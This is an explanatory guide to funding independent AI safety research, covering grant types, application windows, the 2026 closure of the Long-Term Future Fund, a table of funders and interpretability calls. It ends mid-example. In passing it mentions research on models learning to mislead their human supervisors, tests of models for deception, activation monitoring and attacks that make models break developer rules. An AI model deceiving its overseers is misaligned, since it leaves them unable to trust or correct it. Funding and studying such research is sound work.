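# Funding for independent AI safety research: grant programmes, interpretability and application windows

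## What independent AI safety research is and how it is paid for

AI safety research aims to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm. Some of it concerns misuse or security, but the central problem is alignment, which means building a system that does what people intend and keeps doing so once it is too capable for them to check all its work. Researchers run experiments on AI models, write theory, and publish the results as papers or, often, as blog posts.

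Interpretability is the branch of AI safety research that tries to explain what a neural network computes by studying its internal workings. A neural network consists of many simple units called neurons, and each neuron produces a number, its activation, for any input. Training sets the connections between neurons automatically, so engineers can't look up what a particular neuron is for. An interpretability researcher might pick one neuron and ask which other inputs give it the same activation. If a neuron responds as strongly to a striped deckchair as to a photograph of a tabby cat, it probably tracks stripes rather than cats. The question of which inputs produce the same activation comes from a grant application to the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF). *December 2021*, by Bergal, Habryka and colleagues, lists it among the fund's awards. The LTFF was a charitable fund that gave small grants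 to people working on AI safety and other long-term risks until it closed in 2026.

An independent researcher does AI safety research alone or in a small group, without working for an AI company and usually without working for a university. In *Long Term Future Fund application is closing this Friday*, the managers of the Long-Term Future Fund said they wanted projects that needed more than $10,000 and less than about $100,000, and gave as one example a few months' research on an open problem in alignment, ending in some blog posts or videos. Asya Bergal, who chaired the fund, wrote in *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* that the fund was among the first grantmakers to make small grants to individuals. Between March 2022 and March 2023, the fund received 878 applications and funded 263 of them, for about $9.1 million, or roughly $35,000 a grant.

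### Why independent researchers need grants

Independent AI safety researchers have no salary, so they have to apply for funding again every few months. Joe Collman, who works on theoretical approaches to alignment, received grants from the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) in November 2019 and September 2020, and then a third of $35,000. Bergal, Habryka and colleagues report the third grant in *July 2021* and warn that the next renewal would depend more on concrete output.

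A grant is also worth less than a salary of the same size. Bergal, Zhang and colleagues (2023) explain in *April 2023* that the LTFF's managers often aimed for about 70% of what the person would earn in industry, especially for people with no track record. At that rate, someone who could earn $150,000 at a company would get $105,000. The fund offered no health insurance, office or operations support, so grantees had to cover these themselves. Oliver Habryka, one of the managers, thought self-employed people needed 20 to 40% more to cover such costs. On his figures, the $105,000 is worth about as much as a salary of $75,000 to $87,500, unless the manager has already added something for these costs.

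Grants also pay for computing time. Experiments on neural networks run on specialised chips, which most individuals rent. The amounts can be small. Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, in *May 2023 to March 2024*, describe a $1,500 grant to Joshua Clymer that paid only for rented chips and led to a published paper on whether models follow instructions in unfamiliar settings. Andrei Alexandru got $11,300 from the LTFF in 2023 to cover the computing costs of an interpretability challenge.

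The last reason is that donors usually get tax relief only when they give to a registered charity, and most independent researchers don't have one.

Thomas Larsen, who evaluated an LTFF application from the interpretability researcher Joseph Bloom, thought that people generally get more done inside an organisation than on their own, and he encouraged Bloom to apply to several. But he thought Bloom would probably not get a post because so many people compete for them, and in that case he would rather fund Bloom to work alone than lose the work altogether. Bloom received $50,000 for six months.

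### From donor to researcher

A few wealthy donors supply much of the money in AI safety, but they seldom choose the individual researchers themselves. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, gave the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) $675,000 in 2021 through another grantmaker, the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Open Philanthropy, a foundation now called Coefficient Giving, supplied about 45% of the LTFF's money in 2022.

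A donor can give to a fund, whose managers decide where the money goes, or use a platform, which brings applicants and donors together and leaves the decision to the donors or to people they choose to trust. EA Funds, the organisation that ran the LTFF and now runs its successor, argues that a fund hears about small projects that a lone donor would miss, and that it can pay and check each one at low cost. EA Funds was raising money when it made this argument, so it should be discounted somewhat, but the point about cost is hard to dispute. A donor who does the legal and financial checks for a single $5,000 grant could easily spend a good part of $5,000 on them. Platforms can also charge fees. According to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest of funders by Manifund, a platform where anyone can post a project and ask for donations, the newer platform Lightcone Commons adds 5% on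 top of a grant, 3% for the platform and 2% for the evaluators.

An evaluator then assesses the application. At the LTFF, one of the fund managers did this and adjusted the budget, and then the fund's chair and the director of EA Funds reviewed the amount. When managers disagreed they voted, and Zhang and colleagues say they leaned towards funding an application if one manager was very excited and the others were neutral, because they thought an idea one person loves is more likely to be a big success than one nobody minds. In some other programmes, such as the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which calls its evaluators "recommenders", the evaluators only rank the applicants and the funders put up the money.

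A grant can go straight to the researcher, in which case it usually counts as personal income for tax. It can also go to a fiscal sponsor, a registered charity that receives a grant on behalf of someone who has no charity of their own. When the LTFF gave $121,575 to Robert Miles, who makes videos explaining AI safety research, the money went through a sponsor called Ashgro. About $71,000 was his own stipend, and the rest paid for contractors and other expenses. EA Funds was itself a sponsored project of two other charities for years, so a donation could pass through one sponsor to reach the LTFF and another to reach the grantee.

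A charity can't just send a researcher money, because it has to be able to show that the money did charitable work. Manifold's *Legal notes international payments fiscal sponsorship*, which are informal working notes and no substitute for a lawyer, conclude that staff must write down why a project is charitable, not just consider the question and approve it. This is harder when the research plan is open-ended. In late 2021 the managers of the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) liked two such applications, $50,000 for John Wentworth's general alignment research and $60,000 for a period of independent study by Peter Hartree. They passed both to a private funder, in Hartree's case because the public benefit of "independent study" can be hard to prove. In the LTFF's *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund at EA Funds*, published in August 2026, the fund's departing lead gave legal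 friction as one reason for leaving and listed grants to individuals among the kinds that had caused it.

An evaluator's recommendation also doesn't guarantee payment. Staff at Coefficient Giving often recommend grants that a separate legal entity will pay, and that entity does its own checks first. According to Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions (Institutions)*, over 99% of recommended grants are eventually approved, so for most grantees the checks only delay the money.

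### What a grant pays for

A salary grant, which funders often call a "stipend", covers a person's living costs while they do research for a fixed period. Bloom received one of $50,000.

A project grant pays for a defined piece of work and whatever it requires. For example, the LTFF gave Lisa Thiergart and Monte MacDiarmid $40,000 to turn interpretability research they had already written up online into academic papers, with help from outside writers.

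General support goes to an organisation, which can spend it on anything within its mission. In 2025 Coefficient Giving made a three-year general support grant of $25.6 million to BlueDot Impact, which trains people in AI safety. In practice, a project grant to an organisation can work much like general support. Caleb Parikh, who ran EA Funds, pointed out that an organisation with flexible money has a reason to show funders its most attractive project, let them pay for it, and move the money it would have spent there to something they like less. He was evaluating a grant for a workshop by the company Conjecture, and partly because of this worry he judged it only a quarter as cost-effective as it would otherwise have been. A person funded for a single project has much less room to do this.

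A training stipend pays someone to learn. One LTFF grantee, a PhD-level mathematician, got $5,300 to study machine learning for three months and try to reproduce the results of an interpretability paper.

Computing credits let a researcher use someone else's chips or models up to a certain value. They differ from Clymer's $1,500, which was cash that he spent on computing. Credits can be worth a lot. In October 2026, the chip company NVIDIA promised UK safety and security researchers computing worth $250 million over five years. But credits can't pay for living expenses, so a researcher with credits and no stipend still needs a salary grant.

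### How applications open and close

Funders take applications in four ways.

- A closed window has a fixed end date, after which the funder takes no more applications and promises no further round. Grantmaking.ai gave away $1 million in a round that closed in July 2026, and by November had announced no second one.
- A recurring round is a closed window that returns on a known schedule, as the Survival and Flourishing Fund's yearly main round does.
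- Under rolling applications, people apply whenever they like and the funder decides each case as it arrives. The Transformative AI Fund, which replaced the LTFF, works this way.
- Rolling intake with batch decisions means that people apply at any time but the funder decides on many applications together, on set dates. Lightcone Commons does this.

Some programmes combine rounds with rolling applications. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's round has a deadline, but its application form is rolling. According to the fund's *SFF 2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement*, completing the form also requests a fast-track grant, a smaller award that one person can approve before the round ends. The Long-Term Future Fund moved from rounds to rolling applications in 2021, but in early 2025 it was trying rounds again, with a deadline of February 15. Robertson (2026) says in *New AI safety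 funding newsletter* that the newsletter exists because several people running AI safety projects had complained about having to track funders and their application windows.

A request for proposals is a funder's public call for projects on topics it has named, and can have any of the four kinds of window. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that leading AI companies set up, put out calls on biosecurity, cybersecurity, the evaluation of AI agents and synthetic content. Its *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* names 11 recipients, who shared more than $5 million. Calls like these help people whose work already fits the topic but not those with an idea the funder hasn't thought of, which EA Funds gives as a reason to keep a general application open to anyone.

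A regrantor is someone who receives a budget from a donor and decides which grants to make without needing a committee's approval. Marcus Abramovitch, for example, leads a $500,000 fund on Manifund that mostly makes grants of $25,000 to $150,000.

Every application has to meet the funding bar, the minimum quality a funder will support. The bar rises when money is short. The LTFF's managers raised theirs at the end of 2022, around the time the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed, along with a large charitable fund tied to it. Bergal and colleagues estimated that the new bar would have ruled out 28% of the grants they had made earlier that year. The bar rose further, peaked around September 2023, and by the following spring had returned to roughly its early 2023 level. The same proposal could therefore have been funded in mid-2022 and rejected fifteen months later.

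### One small grant

In 2021, an applicant using the pseudonym Gurkenglas, who wanted to know which inputs give a neuron the same activation, asked the LTFF for a three-month salary to build a software tool that would show what the different parts of a neural network do. The fund paid $14,125, or about $4,700 a month. The grant was among the smallest in a batch that ranged from $4,800, for three months' work on how fast AI might advance, to $305,000, for a summer fellowship programme.

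Adam Gleave, the fund manager who evaluated the application, called the approach "somewhat speculative" but thought it was interesting enough to fund, because a better understanding of networks would let people audit them before deploying them. He was open to renewing the grant if the results looked promising.

The grant gave the researcher three months of runway, which is how long a person or group can keep working with the money they have. In 2022 and early 2023, the LTFF's median response time was 29 days. At that speed, a researcher on a three-month grant would have to reapply after about two months, with whatever results they had by then, to avoid a gap in income. Half of applicants waited longer than the median, so they would have to reapply even earlier.

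## Which funders an independent researcher can apply to

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which paid for Gurkenglas's software tool, closed in August 2026. Five funders now accept applications at any time from people working alone: BlueDot Impact, the GTR AI Safety Fund, Lightcone Commons, Manifund and the Transformative AI Fund. The November 1, 2026 edition of Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* lists 13 funders whose expected giving for 2026 totals about $1.85 billion. These five account for about $78 million (4%) of that, and organisations compete for this money too.

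### The funders and their average grants

The figures in this table come from the bulletin. Many are Manifund's best guesses, and some money appears in two rows, for instance when Coefficient Giving funds BlueDot and BlueDot grants that money to others. The average is the 2025 total divided by the number of grants.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Grants in 2025 | Average grant | Expected in 2026 | What a person working alone can do |
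|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409M | 232 | $1.8M | $1B | Apply for field-building money, but rarely for research |
| OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit with a large stake in OpenAI | $0 | 0 | – | $250M | Nothing: it has no application route |
| Longview Philanthropy, an adviser to wealthy donors | $60M | unknown | – | $200M | Wait for an occasional call |
| Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit | $30M | unknown | – | $100M | Send an email, which will probably get no reply |
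| Astralis Foundation, a UK nonprofit | unknown | unknown | – | $100M | Nothing: it takes no unsolicited requests |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $34.3M | 88 | $390,000 | $64M | Apply by form, though most grants go to organisations |
| Lightcone Commons | not yet running | – | – | $45M | Apply at any time |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF) | about $15M | unknown | – | $40M | Post a proposal on Manifund and hope |
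| Schmidt Sciences, a foundation for academic science | $10M | 27 | $370,000 | $20M | Wait for a new call |
| BlueDot Impact | under $10,000 | 17 | $560 | $11M | Apply at any time |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | not yet running | – | – | $10M | Apply at any time |
| Manifund | $5.9M | 144 projects | $41,000 per project | $8M | Apply at any time |
| Transformative AI Fund (2025 figures are the LTFF's) | $1.2M | 20 | $58,000 | $4M | Apply at any time |

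Coefficient Giving's $1 billion is more than half of the total. Manifund took the figure from Muehlhauser's *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026), a recruitment post by one of Coefficient Giving's grantmakers. In September, Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) put the figure at over $1 billion and reported $352 million in commitments in August alone. However, The Next Web (2026) reports that Coefficient Giving is on track to give away $2 billion across all its causes, with about half going to global health charities. The other half would have to cover biosecurity and farm animal welfare as well as AI, so $1 billion for AI doesn't quite fit. I think the most likely explanation is that "commit" includes money for later years. For example, a grant of more than $70 million to Redwood Research, a technical safety lab, covers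 two years.

Some of the other large figures are less reliable. Longview's $200 million figure comes from a hiring page it has since taken down. The OpenAI Foundation said in June that it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for what it calls AI resilience, but it hadn't published a list of them by November.

The averages show which funders make grants of a size an individual might ask for, but they are a poor guide to what a typical applicant gets. Coefficient Giving's grants run from $12,000 to $160 million, and a few very large ones can account for most of the average. Manifund's $41,000 is an average per project, and several donors often fund the same project. Manifund's *Where regrantors give* lists 146 grants that regrantors made between April 2025 and June 2026, worth $2.0 million in all. The average was about $13,700, but 72 of the grants were for about $5,000 or less.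 Five regrantors gave a total of $365,000 to one organisation, Forethought, which studies how the world should handle the arrival of superintelligent AI.

### Why most of the money is closed to individuals

Coefficient Giving, the biggest funder, says it doesn't have enough staff. Muehlhauser expects a new grantmaker there to direct more than $30 million in grants in their first year. At roughly $35,000 a grant, the LTFF's average in 2022 and early 2023, that would take more than 850 grants a year, or three to four every working day. One person can't investigate applications at that rate, so a grantmaker with this much to spend has to make large grants, which go to organisations.

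Coefficient Giving has also moved its staff away from open applications. Its grantmakers increasingly decide what organisation ought to exist and then look for a founder, and they closed a request for proposals to make time for this. One commenter on Muehlhauser's post, who had evaluated grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, found the staff shortage hard to believe. That fund hires temporary staff who spend a month or two on the applications and move millions of dollars to groups that seem good and underfunded, and the commenter asked why Coefficient Giving couldn't do the same.

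Muehlhauser replied that some of those groups want money from other sources, some could use more money but not well enough to meet Coefficient Giving's funding bar, and others are waiting in its queue. He added that finding founders takes much more time than answering applications. I think he partly concedes the point here, since the shortage then results to some extent from how Coefficient Giving has chosen to use its staff. That may well be the right choice for a funder with $1 billion to distribute, but it means individuals have to rely on much smaller funds.

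Individuals, as well as organisations, can still apply to Coefficient Giving's *Funding for work that builds capacity to address risks from transformative AI*, which accepts proposals on a rolling basis for training programmes, events, blogs, podcasts and similar projects. It isn't primarily meant for direct research, so someone might get money to mentor new interpretability researchers but not to do interpretability research. Coefficient Giving aims to decide within three months. It also runs Project Tailwind, a call for people who want to found AI safety organisations, with funding starting at $200,000.

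Coefficient Giving's *Apply for Funding* lists a third option, career development and transition funding, but that programme moved to BlueDot in September 2026. Coefficient Giving says it rarely funds other unsolicited proposals and may not answer them.

Other funders will only pay an institution. Mercor, which runs a platform for hiring experts, announced $5 million for safety research in September 2026 and accepts applications on a rolling basis. The money goes to the researcher's university, nonprofit or company, which must be in the US or UK.

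### Small grants and quick decisions

BlueDot Impact, which began as a training organisation, made only 27 grants before 2026, but by late October it was making about six a day. Most are Rapid Grants of up to $20,000 for running a project, holding an event or testing an idea. The application takes about 15 minutes, and a decision takes five days on average.

A Rapid Grant can pay for the applicant's time and living costs, according to BlueDot's *Career Transition Grants*, and the $14,125 that Gurkenglas received for three months' work would have been within the $20,000 limit. Most people get much less. BlueDot's *Grants* lists a total so far of $4.3 million across 1,359 Rapid Grants, an average of about $3,200. Someone who asks for the maximum is asking for about six times the average and should probably explain why.

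Where the applicant lives matters too. BlueDot can't send money to 23 countries and territories, including China, India and Russia.

Donors and regrantors on Manifund choose which posted projects to fund. About 167 projects received $7.05 million there between January and the start of November 2026. Proposals are public, so applicants have to be comfortable with everyone seeing their plan, their budget and possibly a lack of interest from funders. Applicants can also see what each regrantor has funded before and approach a suitable one.

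The regrantors fund different kinds of work. Ryan Kidd gave $900 so that a student could present interpretability work at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference. Marius Hobbhahn made two $10,000 grants for three months of full-time work on Inspect, a software package for testing AI models. Joel Becker gave $32,000 for a three-month career transition into safety research and software engineering. Marcus Abramovitch's fund aims to decide within about a week. By late September it had made five grants totalling $140,000, an average of $28,000, which is close to the $25,000 minimum of his usual range.

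Open grant rounds can be very competitive. Grantmaking.ai, which Manifund houses, received 581 applications for its $1 million round and funded 33 of them, or just under 6%.

### Enough to live on for six months or more

BlueDot's Career Transition Grants run from $20,000 to $200,000 and go to people who want to move into full-time work on AI safety or biosecurity. BlueDot reports making 84 grants so far, totalling $5.3 million, or about $63,000 each. The application takes about 45 minutes, and decisions take 12 days on average. Applicants have to show what the money would change, such as letting them start sooner or work full-time, but not that they couldn't make the move without it.

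These grants suit an engineer leaving a job better than someone who has already done independent research for three years. The experienced researcher might do better with a Seed Grant, which offers the same amounts for starting a new project or organisation. BlueDot has made 19 Seed Grants, averaging about $79,000, and takes about four weeks to decide.

Jan Beckers, a German technology investor, launched the GTR AI Safety Fund in September 2026 with €50 million to spend over three to seven years. According to Manifund, it funds people rather than set projects, at any career stage and in any country. Applicants send a CV and a proposal of one to three pages, and the fund aims to respond within 21 days with a decision or an invitation to a call. It hasn't published grant sizes, so applicants have to guess how much to ask for.

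Lightcone Commons has more money than the other four open funders together. Oliver Habryka, the former LTFF manager, launched the platform in July 2026. He expected its first round to distribute $15 million to $25 million, but the platform now expects about $45 million. Individuals can apply from anywhere, though Habryka considers it nearly impossible to send money to Russia or India (*Lightcone Commons*, 2026). Lightcone works out whether an individual's research counts as charitable and, if it does, acts as fiscal sponsor. If it doesn't, the application still reaches the funders who can pay for non-charitable work.

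The platform had not published its first-round results by November 1. The only public example was Manifold Markets, which announced that it would receive $275,000, but it is a prediction market company and so a poor guide to what an individual can expect. The second round should close in mid-December, and applications are due three weeks earlier. Some applicants may hear sooner, because invited grantors can make grants on their own without waiting for the round. Habryka hopes that eventually most successful applicants will get at least part of their money this way within one or two weeks.

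Lightcone also imported applications from the LTFF, Manifund and grantmaking.ai, so its evaluators may already have a proposal submitted to one of them.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund also accepts applications, but it rarely funds individuals. In its 2026 main round, it recommended 115 grants to 114 organisations, totalling $63.13 million and averaging about $550,000 per grant.

Some narrower calls also accept individuals. The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that supports emerging technologies, ran a call that closed on October 31, 2026, with decisions due about three months later. It typically offered $30,000 to $100,000 for work on local computing, coordination and accountability, and science that relies heavily on AI. Grantees must release everything as open source, and Foresight strongly prefers people who will work in person at its hubs in San Francisco or Berlin. The amounts, deadlines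 and topics have changed since 2025. *Request for Proposals, AI Safety Grant* describes that year's terms as grants of $10,000 to over $300,000, quarterly deadlines, and a total of $4.5 million to $5.5 million a year.

ILIAD supports basic research on alignment and accepts applications on a rolling basis, including from individuals outside universities. It doesn't publish grant sizes, and it sometimes offers advice instead of money. The Corrigibility Research Fund supports research on AI systems that let people correct them or shut them down. In its first round, it received more than 100 applications and gave $132,000 to eight applicants, or $16,500 each.

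### The closing of the Long-Term Future Fund

Between 2017 and August 2026, the LTFF made more than 820 grants totalling just under $35 million, an average of about $43,000 each. It had shrunk long before it closed. Through 2024 it made 100 to 200 grants a year, together worth about $5 million to $6 million. In 2025 it made 20, together worth $1.2 million. In a version of its website from that year, EA Funds mentioned a recent pause in grantmaking and asked individuals to allow extra time for a reply.

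Caleb Parikh, who led the LTFF, gave his reasons for leaving in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, and noted that the other managers might not share all of them. One was that several large programmes now make AI safety grants, while few others did when the LTFF began. He also thought that full-time grantmaking was a bad way to develop good judgement, because full-time grantmakers spend little time doing research or building organisations, and so find it hard to back promising ideas that others have overlooked. The LTFF had tried to avoid this by using managers who spent most of their time on such work and made grants part-time.

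The managers also had other things to do, and Parikh thought some of them, such as Habryka's work on Lightcone Commons, would achieve more than making grants directly. Finally, the Centre for Effective Altruism, the charity behind EA Funds, bore the legal and reputational risk of unusual grants. Parikh noticed that he was only considering grants the charity could comfortably handle. He thought that limit was reasonable for the charity but didn't want to work within it himself.

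Muehlhauser thinks money goes unspent because too few people are available to investigate grants. Parikh doubts that evaluators' hours are the main constraint on spending billions of dollars well, and worries more about whether anyone will notice the important ideas and act on them. Both could be right about large donors. But evaluators' hours matter a great deal to an individual asking for $30,000, because even the best judgement doesn't help if nobody has time to read the application.

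The LTFF had about $3.7 million left. The managers set aside three quarters of it, about $2.8 million, for existing applicants and other projects within the fund's remit, mostly through the first Lightcone Commons round. The rest, about $0.9 million, went to a new fund. People with pending applications didn't need to reapply. If they had agreed to let the LTFF share their application, it went to Lightcone Commons, and the managers promised to answer them either way.

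Habryka was both an LTFF manager and the head of the platform that would receive most of the money. To avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest, Lightcone waived its 5% fee, worth about $100,000 on the LTFF's contribution of roughly $2 million. A commenter on the announcement was more concerned that, in a field this small, evaluators will often be judging friends and former colleagues, which waiving a fee doesn't address. The commenter accepted that such conflicts were inevitable and only wanted people to acknowledge them, which seems right to me.

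### The Transformative AI Fund

EA Funds launched the Transformative AI Fund in August 2026 to replace the LTFF. Parikh explained that the LTFF's record mostly reflected the judgement of particular people, so a new team shouldn't inherit the name. Giving What We Can, which advises donors, takes the same position in *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* (2026). It won't rely on its earlier evaluation of the LTFF to judge the new fund, and plans a fresh evaluation in early 2027.

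Lowe Lundin, who previously led AI grantmaking at the Astralis Foundation, runs the fund full-time, with Parikh as a part-time adviser. EA Funds has thus chosen the kind of full-time grantmaker that Parikh had doubts about. The argument for a full-time manager is speed, since part-time managers with demanding jobs can easily leave an application unread for weeks.

EA Funds' Transformative AI Fund offers individuals and organisations $10,000 to $150,000 for early-stage work, and rarely more than $300,000. It covers technical research, AI governance and training, among other things, and is always open to applications. The stated response time is six to eight weeks, but according to the application form, responses currently take longer.

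Nobody outside the fund can yet tell how well it works. EA Funds promised a first quarterly report before the end of 2026, but by November 1 it had published neither the report nor any grants. The missing grants are weak evidence of a problem, since its public database didn't yet include third-quarter grants for any of its funds. The more serious concern is that the fund has too little money. At the LTFF's 2025 average of $58,000 per grant, the seed grant would pay for about 16 grants, so the new fund has to raise much more to become what the LTFF was in 2022.

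### Funders who choose their own grantees

JueYan Zhang, a former portfolio manager at BlackRock, founded AISTOF in 2023 to fill urgent gaps quickly. It has made more than 150 grants but has no application form, so researchers need Zhang to notice them. Manifund suggests posting a proposal on its site, where AISTOF made 28 grants worth $2.77 million in the first ten months of 2026, an average of about $99,000. *Find funding fast*, a call for applications from software founders, recommends AISTOF for its speed, along with BlueDot's Rapid Grants.

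Longview Philanthropy looks for grantees through its own research and had no open call in November 2026. Its *Frontier AI Fund* reports that the fund supported 18 organisations in its first nine months, and doesn't mention any individuals.

FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group, set up a grant programme for academics and independent researchers with $12 million from Open Philanthropy. According to FAR.AI's *Grantmaking*, it has few people to evaluate proposals, so it considers only researchers nominated by an expert with a strong track record. All four grants it lists went to people at universities. Independent researchers are eligible, but they need to know an expert who can nominate them, and people outside universities are less likely to.

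The AI Risk Mitigation Fund, which former LTFF managers also help run, funds only projects it finds itself and has not set a date for opening applications. It put about $2 million into the first Lightcone Commons round, so applying there is the simplest way to reach it.

### Government programmes

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, runs the Alignment Project, a pooled fund of more than £27 million for alignment research. The fund's backers include AISTOF, Schmidt Sciences, Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft.

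Before writing a proposal, a researcher without an employer should check whether UK AISI's Alignment Project requires a host organisation. An earlier UK AISI programme, *Systemic AI Safety Fast Grants* (2024), required applicants to live in the UK and have a host that could receive the money. The host could be a university, a business, a civil society organisation or part of government, so an independent researcher didn't need a university post.

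AI Forge, a programme of the US research agencies DARPA and the National Science Foundation, is open only to US universities. It offers about $1.5 million over one year for work on interpretability, control and related topics. The next deadline for abstracts is November 6, 2026, which leaves an independent researcher very little time to find a university team to join.

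## Which programmes pay for interpretability research

Two philanthropic funders have listed interpretability in large public calls for proposals since 2025. Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, set aside about $40 million for many kinds of technical safety research, and Schmidt Sciences offered $300,000 to $1 million per project for interpretability alone. Both wanted researchers to show that looking inside a model works better than studying only its answers. Both calls have closed, and AI Forge is open only to US universities, so most independent researchers now have to apply to funders that cover AI safety in general.

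### What an interpretability project costs

Salary is usually the largest expense for someone working alone. Joseph Bloom's LTFF grant was $50,000 for six months, or about $8,300 a month, while Andrei Alexandru's interpretability challenge needed $11,300 for computing. A project with both expenses would spend more than 80% of its budget on salary.

Interpretability researchers need different computing from other AI researchers. When a company sells access to a model, customers normally send text and get text back. An interpretability researcher needs to record the activations in between, which requires the model's weights, the numbers that determine how strongly one neuron affects another. Some developers publish their weights, so a researcher can download them, rent chips with enough memory to run the model, and record its activations. If the developer keeps the weights secret, an outsider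 needs the developer's help.

Recording a model's activations can take a lot of storage. If one layer represents each word fragment as 4,096 two-byte numbers, saving that layer's activations for a billion word fragments takes about 8 terabytes. Researchers can instead recompute the activations each time they need them, but then they pay for more chip time.

Someone also has to write the software that records activations and changes them while the model runs. Other researchers can then use it for free, so a small grant for a good tool can save many people work. Gurkenglas's grant was for such a tool.

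University projects cost more than Bloom's rate of $100,000 a year. Open Philanthropy recommended $562,128 over two years for David Bau's interpretability research at Northeastern University, or about $281,000 a year. Emma Pierson's group at UC Berkeley received $499,597 over three years, or about $167,000 a year, according to *UC Berkeley — Study on Frontier Model Behavior* (2025) from Good Ventures, the foundation that pays many of the grants Coefficient Giving recommends. University grants usually also pay for students or other staff, so they are a poor guide to how much one person should ask for.

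### Interpretability in the 2023 Lightspeed round

In a general grant round, interpretability proposals compete with proposals on every other topic. Lightspeed Grants ran a round like this in 2023, with Jaan Tallinn as its largest funder, and recommended $9.62 million in grants. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) published the list of Lightspeed grants alongside its own. Seven of the Lightspeed grants have "interpretability" in their names.

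| Grant | Amount |
|---|---|
| Nabeshima Interpretability Study | $88,900 |
| Levoso Algorithm Interpretability | $86,000 |
| Shai Interpretability Research | $75,500 |
| Farnik Interpretability | $60,000 |
| Carroll Developmental Interpretability | $50,900 |
| Jose Interpretability Research | $50,300 |
| Hiremath Interpretability Tools | $1,000 |

These add up to $412,600, or about 4% of the money. The median is $60,000, which would pay one person for about seven months at Bloom's rate.

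The true share was probably higher, since the list gives only a short name for most grants to individuals. Bloom received $52,000 for a "trajectory models study", and a project called "Shard Theory Model Internals" received $116,500. Two organisations also belong at least partly in the count. Timaeus, which studies how structure forms inside a network during training, received $29,400. Apollo Research, which worked on interpretability but also tested models for deception, received $277,169. Adding all four brings the total to about $888,000, or 9%, though this counts all of Apollo's money as interpretability.

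Another eight grants, worth $894,200 in total, have names too general to show what kind of research they funded, such as "Thibodeau Alignment Research" or "LLM Safety Research". If all eight were for interpretability, its share of the round would be about 19%, but that is very unlikely. Grants to groups that do or teach several kinds of safety research, such as FAR.AI, also make the share harder to estimate. Interpretability probably received between about 5% and 14% of the round.

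The Lightspeed figures also leave out money that the same donor, Tallinn, gave in other ways. They list $29,400 for Timaeus, but the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended that Tallinn give Timaeus a further $426,000 in a round that ran at the same time.

None of the seven grants in the table exceeded $88,900, less than a third of the minimum that Schmidt Sciences set for its interpretability call three years later.

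### Open Philanthropy's 2025 call

Open Philanthropy planned to spend its $40 million over five months, and said it could spend much more if the applications were good enough. Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025) lists 21 research areas, seven of them under the heading "model transparency":

- using white-box techniques, which rely on a model's weights or activations, for practical tasks such as changing how the model behaves
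- activation monitoring, in which a small classifier called a probe reads a model's activations to catch harmful behaviour
- finding features, the properties of the input or output that a network represents internally
- toy models, which are small, simplified networks that share some puzzling property with large ones
- externalised reasoning, which means training a model that is weak unless it writes out its reasoning in words
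- benchmarks for comparing interpretability methods
- new kinds of model that are easier to understand from the start.

Open Philanthropy starred its favourite areas and put a dagger next to those where it set a higher bar. Of these seven, only the practical use of white-box techniques got a star, and only the new kinds of model got a dagger. Four of the call's eight starred areas were about attacking and defending models, for example by finding inputs that make a model break its developer's rules. Interpretability was therefore a large part of the call but not its main priority. One closely related starred area outside the seven was for research on using a model's internal structure to estimate the chance of outputs too rare to find by testing.

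Open Philanthropy admitted that the list leaned towards areas its evaluators already knew and wasn't meant to rank the most important research. A grantmaker's background can therefore affect which topics a call includes. Jake Mendel, who makes technical safety grants at Coefficient Giving, used to work at Apollo Research. According to MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, people who join Coefficient Giving through MATS, a programme that places trainees with mentors in AI safety, may also help write a section of a future call. This usually involves reading the literature and consulting many outside experts.

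Applicants first sent a 300-word expression of interest, which Open Philanthropy aimed to answer within two weeks. It then invited promising applicants to send a research plan, timeline and budget. For a small grant, these and a short video call would usually be enough for a decision, while larger grants needed more discussion. Applicants could send several ideas, and could apply even if they weren't sure they would accept the money, because the call for proposals was partly an experiment to gauge demand (2025).

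Most grants were to be between $50,000 and $5 million. A researcher could ask for computing costs alone, or for salaries and expenses on a single project lasting six months to two years. The bottom of that range was close to what Bloom and the Lightspeed grantees received, so someone working alone could realistically apply. New organisations could apply too, but had to meet a higher standard and undergo more checks.

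While *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025) was open, Open Philanthropy aimed to decide within about two months of the application. A later version of the page counted two months from the full proposal, which leaves out the wait for the first reply and the time spent writing the proposal. Applications closed on April 15, 2025, but the form stayed open until July 15 for people whom Open Philanthropy had asked to revise their idea. Others could still apply during those three months, but they faced a high bar and slower replies.

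There doesn't seem to be a public list of the call's grants, so outsiders can't tell how much went to interpretability. One of the grants gave Redwood Research $1.1 million to work with outside researchers on topics in the call. Grants like this let individuals work with Redwood without applying to Coefficient Giving themselves.

Coefficient Giving has also made other grants for interpretability and related work, which may or may not have come from the call. Longterm Wiki's database entry *Grant* (2026) records $743,500 in April 2025 for interpretability research that Christopher Potts leads at Stanford. In February 2026, George Washington University's *New Research Aims to Curb Deception in AI Systems* (2026) announced $820,000 for Shi Feng's work on how models learn to mislead their human supervisors. Schmidt Sciences is also funding Feng's work.

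### Showing that a method is worth using

A method can reveal something interesting about a model and still be less useful than a much simpler one. Open Philanthropy's *TAIS RFP* (2025), the guide to the research areas in its call for proposals, has several examples. Durmus and colleagues found that changing a model's internal features was no better at reducing its bias than writing a better prompt. Wu and Hilton found that a method based on activations was worse at estimating the chance of rare outputs than one that needed no access to the model's internals.

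The guide therefore requires applicants to compare white-box methods with the strongest alternatives. Take someone who wants to detect when a model is about to say something false:

1. They collect statements the model makes, label each one true or false, and record the activations as the model produces it.
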